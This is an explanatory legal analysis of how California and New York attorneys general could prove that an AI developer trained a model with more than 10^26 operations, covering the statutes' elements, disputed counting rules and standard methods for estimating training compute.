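# How state attorneys general could prove that an AI developer crossed a training-compute threshold

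## The 10^26 threshold and who decides whether a developer has crossed it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act impose safety duties on the companies building the largest AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has a similar law. The California and New York acts cover a developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or has begun to train one and intends to use that many. The developer calculates the number itself, and neither act requires it to show anyone the calculation.

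In both states, the attorney general can sue for penalties. An attorney general who doubts a developer's claim to be below the threshold has to prove that the developer crossed it, and the developer holds most of the evidence. No such case was publicly known by early December 2026, so any account of how a court would read the two acts on this point is an interpretation that a judge may not share.

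### Training, operations and chips

A model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. The developer's software feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The software repeats this over trillions of words. Developers call this first long run pretraining, and they usually keep adjusting the weights afterward. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt scored.

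Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, or FLOP, short for "floating-point operation". Floating point is the format in which computers usually hold numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of operations. Both statutes also count operations on integers, so switching number formats does not lower a developer's total.

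Training runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many operations at once. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of recent data-centre chips, would need 10^11 seconds, or a little under 3,200 years, to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days at full speed. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a real run takes longer or needs more chips. A developer therefore does not cross the threshold by accident on a few spare machines. Nobody counts the operations one by one, so the total is always calculated, and people can disagree about how to calculate it.

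### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators were worried about dangerous capability, and compute is a stand-in for it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can also know roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, described the goal of any threshold as a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" that correlates with the risk a policy addresses, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

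President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI introduced the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union adopted a compute threshold in its AI Act in June 2024. That same year, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill that also included a compute threshold, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as a pared-down successor to that bill. Compute is now the most common way for a law to define a frontier model, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

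The threshold is a crude test, as its supporters concede. LawAI called compute thresholds an excellent initial filter, but recommended pairing them with other tools, such as capability evaluations, and warned that any fixed number will go out of date. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can pass on much of the large model's skill with little compute. A developer can also improve a trained model's answers by using more compute when it responds. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the full text).

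Because the threshold measures only compute, an attorney general does not have to rebut a developer's evidence that its model is harmless, but also cannot prove the case by showing that the model is dangerous. Section 5 of SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally. This may help the state in a dispute over which computation counts toward the total, but it does not let a court treat 9 × 10^25 operations as more than 10^26.

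### What the state must prove

The two acts share most of their wording. The New York column below follows the amended RAISE Act as the New York State Senate published it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Foundation model: trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks (Bus. and Prof. Code 22757.11(f)) | Same definition (Gen. Bus. Law 1420(6)) |
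| Training compute | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (22757.11(i)) | Same (1420(9)) |
| Size of developer | More than $500 million in gross revenue, with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year (22757.11(j)) | Same (1420(10)) |
| Link to the state | No separate element | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York (1425) |
| Breach | One of the failures listed in 22757.15(a) | One of the failures listed in 1427(1) |
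| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Few developers of large language models will want to contest the first row, because a company that sells a general-purpose assistant has more or less advertised that its model is general in output and adaptable in use. A developer of a very large but specialised system, such as one for protein structures or weather, would have a stronger case for contesting it.

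The compute element covers the original training run and also later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which leaves much room for dispute over what to count. The definition of "frontier developer" in section 22757.11(h) covers a person who has trained a frontier model and also one who has "initiated the training", and it is enough that the person "intends to use" the necessary computing power. The state therefore has to prove the total compute used for a finished model, but for a run still in progress it could try to prove the developer's plan from budgets or chip reservations. A developer that sets out to use 2 × 10^26 operations would be covered from the first day. A developer might reply that a "frontier model" is by definition one that "was trained" with the necessary compute, so no frontier model exists until the run has passed the threshold. Courts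 dislike readings that make statutory words redundant, as this one would for the words about initiating and intending, but none has ruled on it.

Revenue should be easier to prove than compute, because companies keep accounts of revenue for tax authorities and investors but don't keep comparable accounts of training operations. Two details can still decide a case. First, affiliates' revenue counts, and an affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A large group's revenue therefore counts toward the total for a small laboratory inside it, but a rich minority investor's revenue may not. Second, the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $300 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 is not a "large frontier developer" during 2026, whatever it trained, and becomes one on 1 January 2027.

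That date matters because both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. Section 22757.15 opens with "A large frontier developer that fails", and section 1427 authorises a penalty where "a large frontier developer" commits one of the listed failures. Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, must report critical safety incidents (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York), and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that has raised billions, spent them on chips and earned little so far can therefore owe duties under either act without facing a civil penalty under these clauses. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a developer is over both thresholds.

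Both states' acts list the same failures: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own frontier AI framework. The framework, the central document under both acts, is a large frontier developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A developer that wrongly believes or claims that it is below the threshold will probably not have published one, so the missing document is the natural breach to plead. An attorney general can easily prove that the document is missing, so the case depends almost entirely on proving the compute figure.

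Under the text of both acts, it matters little whether the developer made an honest mistake. Both excuse a statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, but neither extends that excuse to a failure to publish. An attorney general could therefore argue that a sincere miscalculation is still a violation. Good faith might still affect the penalty, because both penalty clauses tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

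A $1 million penalty is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and the state could easily spend more than that on experts. An attorney general would therefore want to plead each missing document as a separate violation: the framework, the transparency report for each model, and each summary of the risks from internal use, which large frontier developers must send to the state every three months by default. But neither act defines how to count violations. In California only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, and the New York act creates no private right of action, so if the attorney general decides that a case is not worth the cost, nobody else can sue to collect the penalty.

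New York's act also requires the state to show that the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A publicly available chatbot with users in Manhattan should meet this requirement, but a model that an out-of-state company uses only internally might not. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Empire AI, a research consortium, is also exempt. SB 53 has no territorial clause, but the ordinary limits on a state's power over out-of-state companies still apply.

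### Self-classification

Neither act sets up a procedure for deciding who is covered, and no agency rules on the question. Each company calculates or estimates its own compute. If the total is below 10^26, the company does nothing, and there is no form for reporting that result.

A developer above the line does not have to publish its training compute figure either. The transparency report under section 22757.12 must give the model's release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments. New York requires the same items, and neither list includes training compute. An investigator therefore has no official figures from competitors to compare with a suspect developer's.

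New York comes closer to having a remedy. Its act assigns implementation to DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and large frontier developers must also register with the office. DIGIT could plausibly ask registrants for compute figures, but the companies that register are those that already accept that the act covers them. The text does not settle the much harder question of whether DIGIT could demand a figure from a company that says the act does not cover it.

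Outsiders disagree about whether any developer has crossed the threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside analysts' estimates that a few models exceeded it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets the threshold and that it lies several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The article also counts roughly five to eight companies as already covered by the law. That is hard to reconcile with its first claim, because a company with no model above the threshold is a frontier developer only if it has begun training one that will exceed it. Carnegie's account is more credible because it rests on analysts' estimates and doesn't have this problem. Still, a developer's lawyer could cite the disagreement between two well-known research institutions in court.

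The California legislature anticipated this problem. Section 22757.14 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider, among other factors, "external verifiability", with the aim of definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". It must also consider how simple the definitions are to apply and whether a person can tell before training begins that they will apply. These aims can conflict. For example, a developer can easily know its planned compute in advance, but that figure is hard for anyone else to check. Outsiders can check revenue more easily, but they learn little about the model from it.

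In litigation, a developer might cite the clause as evidence that the legislature doubted whether outsiders could verify who meets the current definition. The state could answer that the clause concerns the drafting of future definitions and has no bearing on how a court weighs evidence under the current one. The state's answer seems stronger because the clause is addressed to the Department of Technology and contains no rule of proof.

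The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department collected public comments until 1 June 2026 through a form on its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026, and no published report had surfaced by early December. The department can only recommend changes to the act, and the legislature would have to make them. The RAISE Act has no counterpart to the verifiability clause, but DIGIT must report annually from 2028 and include any updates to the act that it recommends.

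Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Late amendments replaced that power with the Department of Technology's report, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. An attorney general who finds the compute test unworkable therefore can't adjust it and has to litigate the definition that the legislature enacted.

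*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the act as letting companies devise their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that California faces at the outset. The developer first decides whether it is covered, and the only way to overrule that decision under SB 53 is for the attorney general to sue and persuade a court. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel Governor Newsom convened in the autumn of 2026 has proposed requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The proposal is only a recommendation for now, and it covers a different quantity from the compute used to train a given model.

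### Dates, and federal attempts to displace the acts

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state's attorney general cannot yet bring a case under it.

Under Section 5 of SB 53, the act does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. The main federal moves so far have been a December 2025 executive order, a March 2026 White House legislative framework and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of them is a statute. But the executive order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In autumn 2026 the department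 folded that group into a wider Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates the department's civil litigation on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is the current threat in Congress to state AI laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own substantive duties on AI developers for incident reports, outside audits and risk disclosure (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Democrats will control both chambers from January. At the start of December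 there was still no comprehensive federal law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would itself cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations, so even under a federal law like it, someone would still have to prove that a developer had crossed the same threshold.

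## Deciding which computation counts towards the threshold

Anyone calculating a model's training compute must first decide which operations to count. A developer typically trains small trial models first, uses other models to generate some of the training text, loses some work to crashes, and keeps adjusting the weights long after the main run. The same model may fall well below 10^26 operations if the developer counts only the main run, and well above if a state counts everything.

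Both acts state in a single sentence which computation counts. In the AGORA copy of SB 53, section 22757.11(i)(2) requires the total to include "computing for the original training run", "any subsequent" round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The amended New York act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same rule in section 1420(9)(b).

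### The wording of the counting rule

The word "include" may matter most. Courts usually read it as introducing examples, so a state would argue that the main run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the minimum that must be counted. The total would then be all the computing power the model "was trained using", a phrase from the statute's preceding paragraph. A developer would reply that every item on the list is a step in training, and that a court should add only things of the same kind. Even on the state's reading, a disputed item counts only if the developer used it to train this particular model.

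"Computing for" the run is a broader phrase than "operations performed in" the run. It arguably covers the computation used to write practice problems for the run. A developer would say that "for" is just the ordinary word, and that the phrase means the computing that makes up the run.

Some other words favour one side more clearly. "The original training run" is singular, which helps a developer exclude abandoned runs and experiments. "Any subsequent" has no time limit and no minimum, so a developer's updates after release count too. A model that had used 9.5 × 10^25 operations at release could cross the threshold a year later through fine-tuning alone. Because the list ends with "other material modifications", the legislature apparently regarded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material, so a developer would struggle to exclude a round of fine-tuning as too small to matter.

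The threshold applies to each model separately. A developer that trains three unrelated models with 5 × 10^25 operations each is below it. If a developer makes ten variants of one base model, each variant's total includes the base run and that variant's own modifications, but not the work on the other nine.

### Rules from outside the two states

The European Union has had to answer the same questions. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold. A recital to the act counts computation used before deployment in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as synthetic data generation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list what to include and exclude,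 and say that developers should, as a general rule, count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Either side could offer the guidelines in an American court to show how one regulator decided what to count, but they interpret a different law and are not binding even in Europe.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that a developer count all the computation it spends on a project upstream of the final system, except freely available resources from elsewhere and work done solely to reduce risks to society. They argue that a developer can game a narrower rule by moving work out of the part that counts. The broader count would favor a state, but the state should be careful about citing the paper, which starts from the premise that laws of this kind leave the accounting ambiguous and does not interpret any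 particular law.

### Text generated during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts and adjusting the weights both take operations. When the attempts are long, generating them can take more operations than adjusting the weights.

The state has much the stronger argument that computing used to write a model's attempts during reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold. A developer could argue that writing attempts is only running the model, and that training means the operations that change the weights. But the acts include computing for reinforcement learning, which cannot be done without attempts. The European Commission uses a narrower count, limited to computation that directly contributes to changes in the weights, but only for models that do not pose systemic risk. Neither state's legislators chose that limit, though they could have.

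It is harder to decide whether to count the computation used to train a reward model, a separate model that developers often train to score the attempts. The EU guidelines exclude this computation. A state could argue that it is also computing for reinforcement learning, while a developer could argue that the reward model is a different model because it has its own weights. The statute's text does not strongly favour either argument.

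### Synthetic training data

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. A state would argue that generating it counts as computing for the training run, especially if the developer produced it only for that run. A developer would call it preparation, like scanning books. The developer would add that EU legislators named synthetic data generation in 2024, while California's legislators, a year later, named only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

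Whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic training text is probably the hardest of these questions to decide. For the main training run, the developer's argument for excluding it is slightly more natural, since few people would say that writing a textbook is part of teaching from it. The state's argument for counting it is stronger when the synthetic text is used for fine-tuning. If a model writes a hundred answers and the developer trains the same model on the best ten, the process is close to reinforcement learning, and the state could reasonably ask a court to treat the two alike.

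Under the EU guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate all hundred answers in that example, because it needed all of them to find the best ten. The guidelines exclude computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text. Synthetic data bought from another company raises a further problem in California and New York. Both states define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and the seller used the computing power that generated the data.

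Whichever way a court rules, the result will be a bit arbitrary. Casper and colleagues point out that machine-written data is cheaper than human-written data but takes a lot of computation to produce, whereas human writing takes none. On the state's reading, which counts that computation, two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one developer paid people to write the examples.

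### Crashes, abandoned runs and experiments

When a long training run crashes, the software goes back to the last saved copy of the weights and repeats the lost steps. A developer could argue that the lost steps should not count because they had no effect on the finished model. The state's reading, that they count, seems better because the acts measure the computing power used, even if a run without crashes would have needed less.

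The same argument applies to recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The EU guidelines exclude these repeated operations, while Casper and colleagues would count them. Neither state act excludes them, and the chips do perform them. Recomputation is one reason an estimate based on a model's size can differ from one based on chip use.

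Suppose a developer trains for a month, dislikes the result, discards the weights and starts again. The state could argue that the failed month was part of producing the final model. But the developer can reply that "the original training run" is singular and that nothing from the first attempt survives in the second. The EU's guidelines would probably favour the developer too, since they leave out computation that helps only through lessons people learned from it. If the second attempt starts from the first one's weights, however, the developer has not abandoned the first attempt, and it should count.

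Small experiments are even easier for the developer to exclude from the count. A laboratory may train hundreds of small models to choose settings for the big one, but each is a separate model. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an April draft of the EU rules, expressly excluded prototyping, smaller test runs and the tuning of settings. The state would have to argue that the experiments were computation for the main run, which would mean that almost everything a laboratory does counts.

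Both acts count "any" fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that only teaches a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt such fine-tuning so that the threshold doesn't discourage it. A developer can probably leave out the computation used to test a finished model for dangerous abilities, because testing doesn't train the model.

### Distilled models and the clause that New York repealed

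In distillation, counting only the computation used to train the small "student" model can leave out much of the work, because the large "teacher" model also had to be trained. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say that the developer partly distilled V3 from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and that the $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1.

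The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article containing this definition and replaced it with text that has no distillation clause. A legal commentary on Mondaq, written between the original signing and the amendment, had predicted that the clause would survive.

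A developer accused of leaving out a teacher model's compute will argue that New York's legislators knew how to cover distilled models and chose to stop doing so. It also has a better argument, which doesn't depend on why the distillation clause was removed. If the teacher's operations had already counted toward the student's total, every distilled student of a frontier model would have exceeded 10^26 operations, and the legislature would hardly have needed a separate clause with its own cost limit.

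The state can answer that the legislature replaced everything at once and made no particular decision about distillation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments met her concerns by aligning the act with California's. That aim would explain a wholesale replacement, and it is little evidence of what the legislature intended for distillation. A developer might still use the governor's complaint to argue that courts should not stretch the new wording.

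How much the repeal matters depends on who trained the teacher and how large it was:

- If the developer trained its own teacher with more than 10^26 operations, the repeal barely helps. The teacher is itself a frontier model, so the developer is covered anyway. At most it avoids a separate transparency report for the student.
- If another company trained the teacher, the repeal helps more, because the student now has to cross the threshold on its own count. But the original act put its duties on a "large developer", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models in total. It would have missed many small companies that distilled a rival's model.
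- If the developer used 8 × 10^25 operations on its own teacher and 3 × 10^25 on the student, only the sum crosses the threshold. The repealed clause never reached this case, since the teacher was not a frontier model. The state would have to argue that training the teacher was computing for the student's run.

That last argument looks weak. Casper and colleagues would count the computation used to train the teacher model, and they read the EU's draft as counting it too, but the final EU guidelines leave it out. The operations that train the student on the teacher's outputs still count under both acts. Whether the operations that generate those outputs count is the same question as for any other synthetic data. The repeal should carry almost no weight in California, because a deletion by New York's legislators in 2026 is poor evidence of what California's legislators meant in 2025.

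### Merged models and models built on another company's work

A developer can combine several trained models by averaging their weights. The averaging takes almost no computation, so a developer might count only the training of the largest model. The state would count the training of every model, as the EU guidelines do, and this seems right because the merged weights are the product of all that training. The state must avoid counting shared work twice, however. If a base model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and a developer merges two variants of it that each took another 10^25, the total is 8 × 10^25. Two models trained separately from scratch, with 6 × 10^25 operations each, would come to 1.2 × 10^26. A developer could still object that averaging is not training, and that the counting rule mentions only a single "preceding foundation model".

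On a literal reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer if one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It is probably a frontier model, because the counting rule includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, and neither company has.

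The state could argue that the second company "used" the first one's computing power by building on its weights, but that stretches the meaning of the word. Casper and colleagues mention that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a separate threshold for further work on an already covered model. A court could also notice that SB 53 has no such threshold.

New York is in a better position when the two companies cooperate. Its act defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could treat joint developers as one person and add up their operations. California's SB 53 does not define "person". It counts affiliates' revenue together but has no such provision for compute, so a corporate group might try to split a training project between two subsidiaries. A California court might still count the subsidiaries' compute together, but the state would have to persuade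 it to.

Under the EU's draft rule, a company that modified a model would have had to add the original model's training compute to its own if it knew, or should have known, the amount. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the final test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The second company in the example used a little over a fifth, which is below that limit. Casper and colleagues would not count the computation used to train free, open models, except perhaps those that the developer itself had recently released. Without that exception, a developer could release a half-trained model, resume training it, and leave the earlier computation out of its total.

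### A worked example

The figures below are invented and are in units of 10^25 operations, so the threshold is 10. Casper and colleagues propose the "whole-project rule". The last column gives the more likely reading of the two state acts.

| Computation | Amount | EU rule | Whole-project rule | State acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 6.0 | Count | Count | Count |
| Weight changes in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Count | Count | Count |
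| Text generated during reinforcement learning | 2.0 | Count | Count | Probably count |
| Steps lost in crashes | 0.2 | Unclear | Count | Probably count |
| Private synthetic data for the main run | 1.5 | Count | Count | Could go either way |
| An abandoned run | 2.0 | Probably leave out | Count | Probably leave out |
| Small experiments | 1.0 | Leave out | Count | Probably leave out |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | 5.0 | Leave out | Count | Probably leave out |

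A developer that counts only changes to the weights gets a total of 7 × 10^25 operations. The whole-project rule gives 18.7 × 10^25, and the EU rule gives at least 10.5 × 10^25. Under the state acts, the total is 9.2 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 10.7 × 10^25 with it, so the case would depend on the synthetic data, the item that the acts address least clearly. An attorney general would do better to pick a model whose main run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together exceed 10^26 operations without counting anything else. The state's expert should also give a separate figure for each item, so that a judge who rejects one can subtract it.

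### Plans to cross the threshold

A developer can also qualify as a frontier developer based on the computing power it plans to use, if a court accepts that the words "initiated the training" and "intends to use" would otherwise have no effect.

Other parts of the acts also help the state. Both acts define catastrophic risk to include risk from a frontier developer's "development" of a frontier model. Section 1428 of the New York act forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. These provisions read more naturally if a model can be a frontier model while it is still in training. A developer could answer that development often continues after a model has passed 10^26 operations, so the provisions would still have effect under its reading.

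Even if the state wins that argument, most of the duties also refer to frontier models, and some cannot apply until much later.

| Duty | Who owes it | Words that trigger it | Before the total passes 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer; the framework "applies to" its frontier models | Yes, on the state's reading |
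| File a disclosure statement (New York only) | Large frontier developers | To "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model | Yes, on the state's reading |
| Send summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | "Internal use of its frontier models" | Only if staff already use the unfinished model and the developer has assessed the risk |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | An incident involving "its frontier models" | Arguable |
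| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Risk from "its frontier models" | Arguable |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | "Deploying" a frontier model | No, unless the developer releases an early version, and then arguable |

The framework is the most useful of these to an attorney general because it depends mainly on the developer's status. In New York, the attorney general may also be able to plead that the disclosure statement is missing, since the penalty clause covers a failure to "transmit" a required document and filing with DIGIT is arguably a form of transmitting.

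The argument about intention can decide the whole case when a run stops early. If the run goes to plan, the argument affects only when the duties began, perhaps by a few weeks or months. Suppose a developer with enough revenue plans to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but likes the results and stops at 8 × 10^25. The state would argue that it was a large frontier developer during the run and should have had a framework, while the developer would argue that no frontier model ever existed. A judge may be reluctant to penalise a company over a model that the act would not have covered if the company had planned a smaller run. "Intends" is also in the present tense, so the developer's status probably ends when it gives up the plan.

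The planned total includes later stages of training because the definition of frontier developer refers back to the counting rule. A developer that plans 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore planning to cross the threshold, and would be covered when pretraining begins.

Proving intention is harder if the developer kept its options open. A company that budgets for 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and may extend the run if the results are good, has not clearly decided to cross the threshold. The European Commission avoids this difficulty by asking what a developer can reasonably foresee. It expects developers to estimate their total computation before the main run starts and to keep monitoring it afterward. Neither state act requires an estimate, so the state would have to look for evidence of intention in the developer's plans and budgets.

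*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the federal bill that may displace the state acts, defines a frontier developer more narrowly. It keeps the words about initiating training but omits "intends to use". It would also count a "substantial modification" where the state acts refer to "material modifications". If Congress passed it in that form, a case based on an unfinished run would be harder to bring.

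### Who could settle the counting rule

Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulator, DIGIT, can make rules directly, so the state could clear up much of this without new legislation. DIGIT could publish a list like the EU's, but no DIGIT guidance on counting had surfaced by early December 2026.

As an agency, DIGIT can fill in a statutory definition but can't rewrite it. If it issued a rule that counted the training of teacher models, developers could object that the legislature had just removed the distillation clause. A rule on synthetic data or on text generated during reinforcement learning would be easier to defend, because it would interpret words that are still in the act. Developers might also object if the state applied a new rule to models they had already finished training. California's courts would not have to follow a New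 York rule, but a judge interpreting the same sentence with no other official guidance might well find it persuasive.

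## Calculating training compute from a model or from its hardware

Once the parties know which computation counts, they can estimate how much of it there was by two standard methods. The first uses the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which largely determine how many operations the training took. The second uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes both methods and comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. The European Commission describes the same two methods in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. Neither state act prescribes a method, so an expert witness could use either, but a careful one would use both.

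### Counting from the model

The formula is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A parameter here is one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The software then works backward from the error in the model's prediction to calculate how each weight should change and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the first step, so together they add four operations. The figure comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model that writes code, gives the same derivation.

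Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, so a developer could try to count the pair as one operation and halve its total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its database, counts them as two operations, to match how manufacturers usually state chip speeds. That is also the more natural reading of "operations". An investigator should still check which convention the developer used in its own spreadsheets.

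Only active parameters count because some models leave most of their weights unused on any given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The other experts perform no operations on that token. Reflection's Beam model, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters. With all of them it gives 7.2 × 10^25, which is too high by a factor of about 21. The European Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some "dense" models, meaning models without experts. If a state's expert applied that version to a mixture-of-experts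 model, the developer's lawyers could easily expose the error on cross-examination.

The number of training tokens includes every token the model processed, counting repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model was trained 164 times over on a data set of 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. Using the size of the data set instead would undercount them by a factor of 164.

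The formula leaves out two kinds of work that can matter:

- **Attention.** The model compares each token with the ones before it, and the cost per token grows with the length of the passage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this cost as small if the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token) is more than a twelfth of the passage length in tokens. For a conventional dense model with a width of 8,192, attention adds about 8% on passages of 8,192 tokens, but more than doubles the total on passages of 131,072.
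- **Recomputation.** If the software recalculates all the intermediate results that it discarded to save memory, it repeats the forward pass, which turns the 6 into 8.

Attention is usually the smaller problem, because developers tend to train on very long passages only in a short stage near the end. Reflection put attention at about 2% of the total in Beam's pretraining, and trained on passages of about 512,000 tokens for only about a day. But experts can differ by a factor of two on the attention term. *CWM* counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, whereas *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses a formula twice as large. The Commission's footnote on attention doesn't help, because it applies the one-twelfth test to the number of parameters instead of the width, and any large model passes that test.

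Recomputation could determine whether a developer crossed the threshold. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data-centre operator declares a run as 10^25 operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If repeated operations count, as they probably do under the state acts, a developer that reports 7.5 × 10^25 operations from the formula but recomputed everything would have used 10^26.

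A developer knows its model's size and the number of training tokens exactly, so its figure for pretraining compute should be right to within a few percent once its engineers have accounted for attention and recomputation. An outsider often has to guess both inputs, and the errors multiply.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware formula is:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

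Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. The Commission takes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, assumes 50% utilization, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

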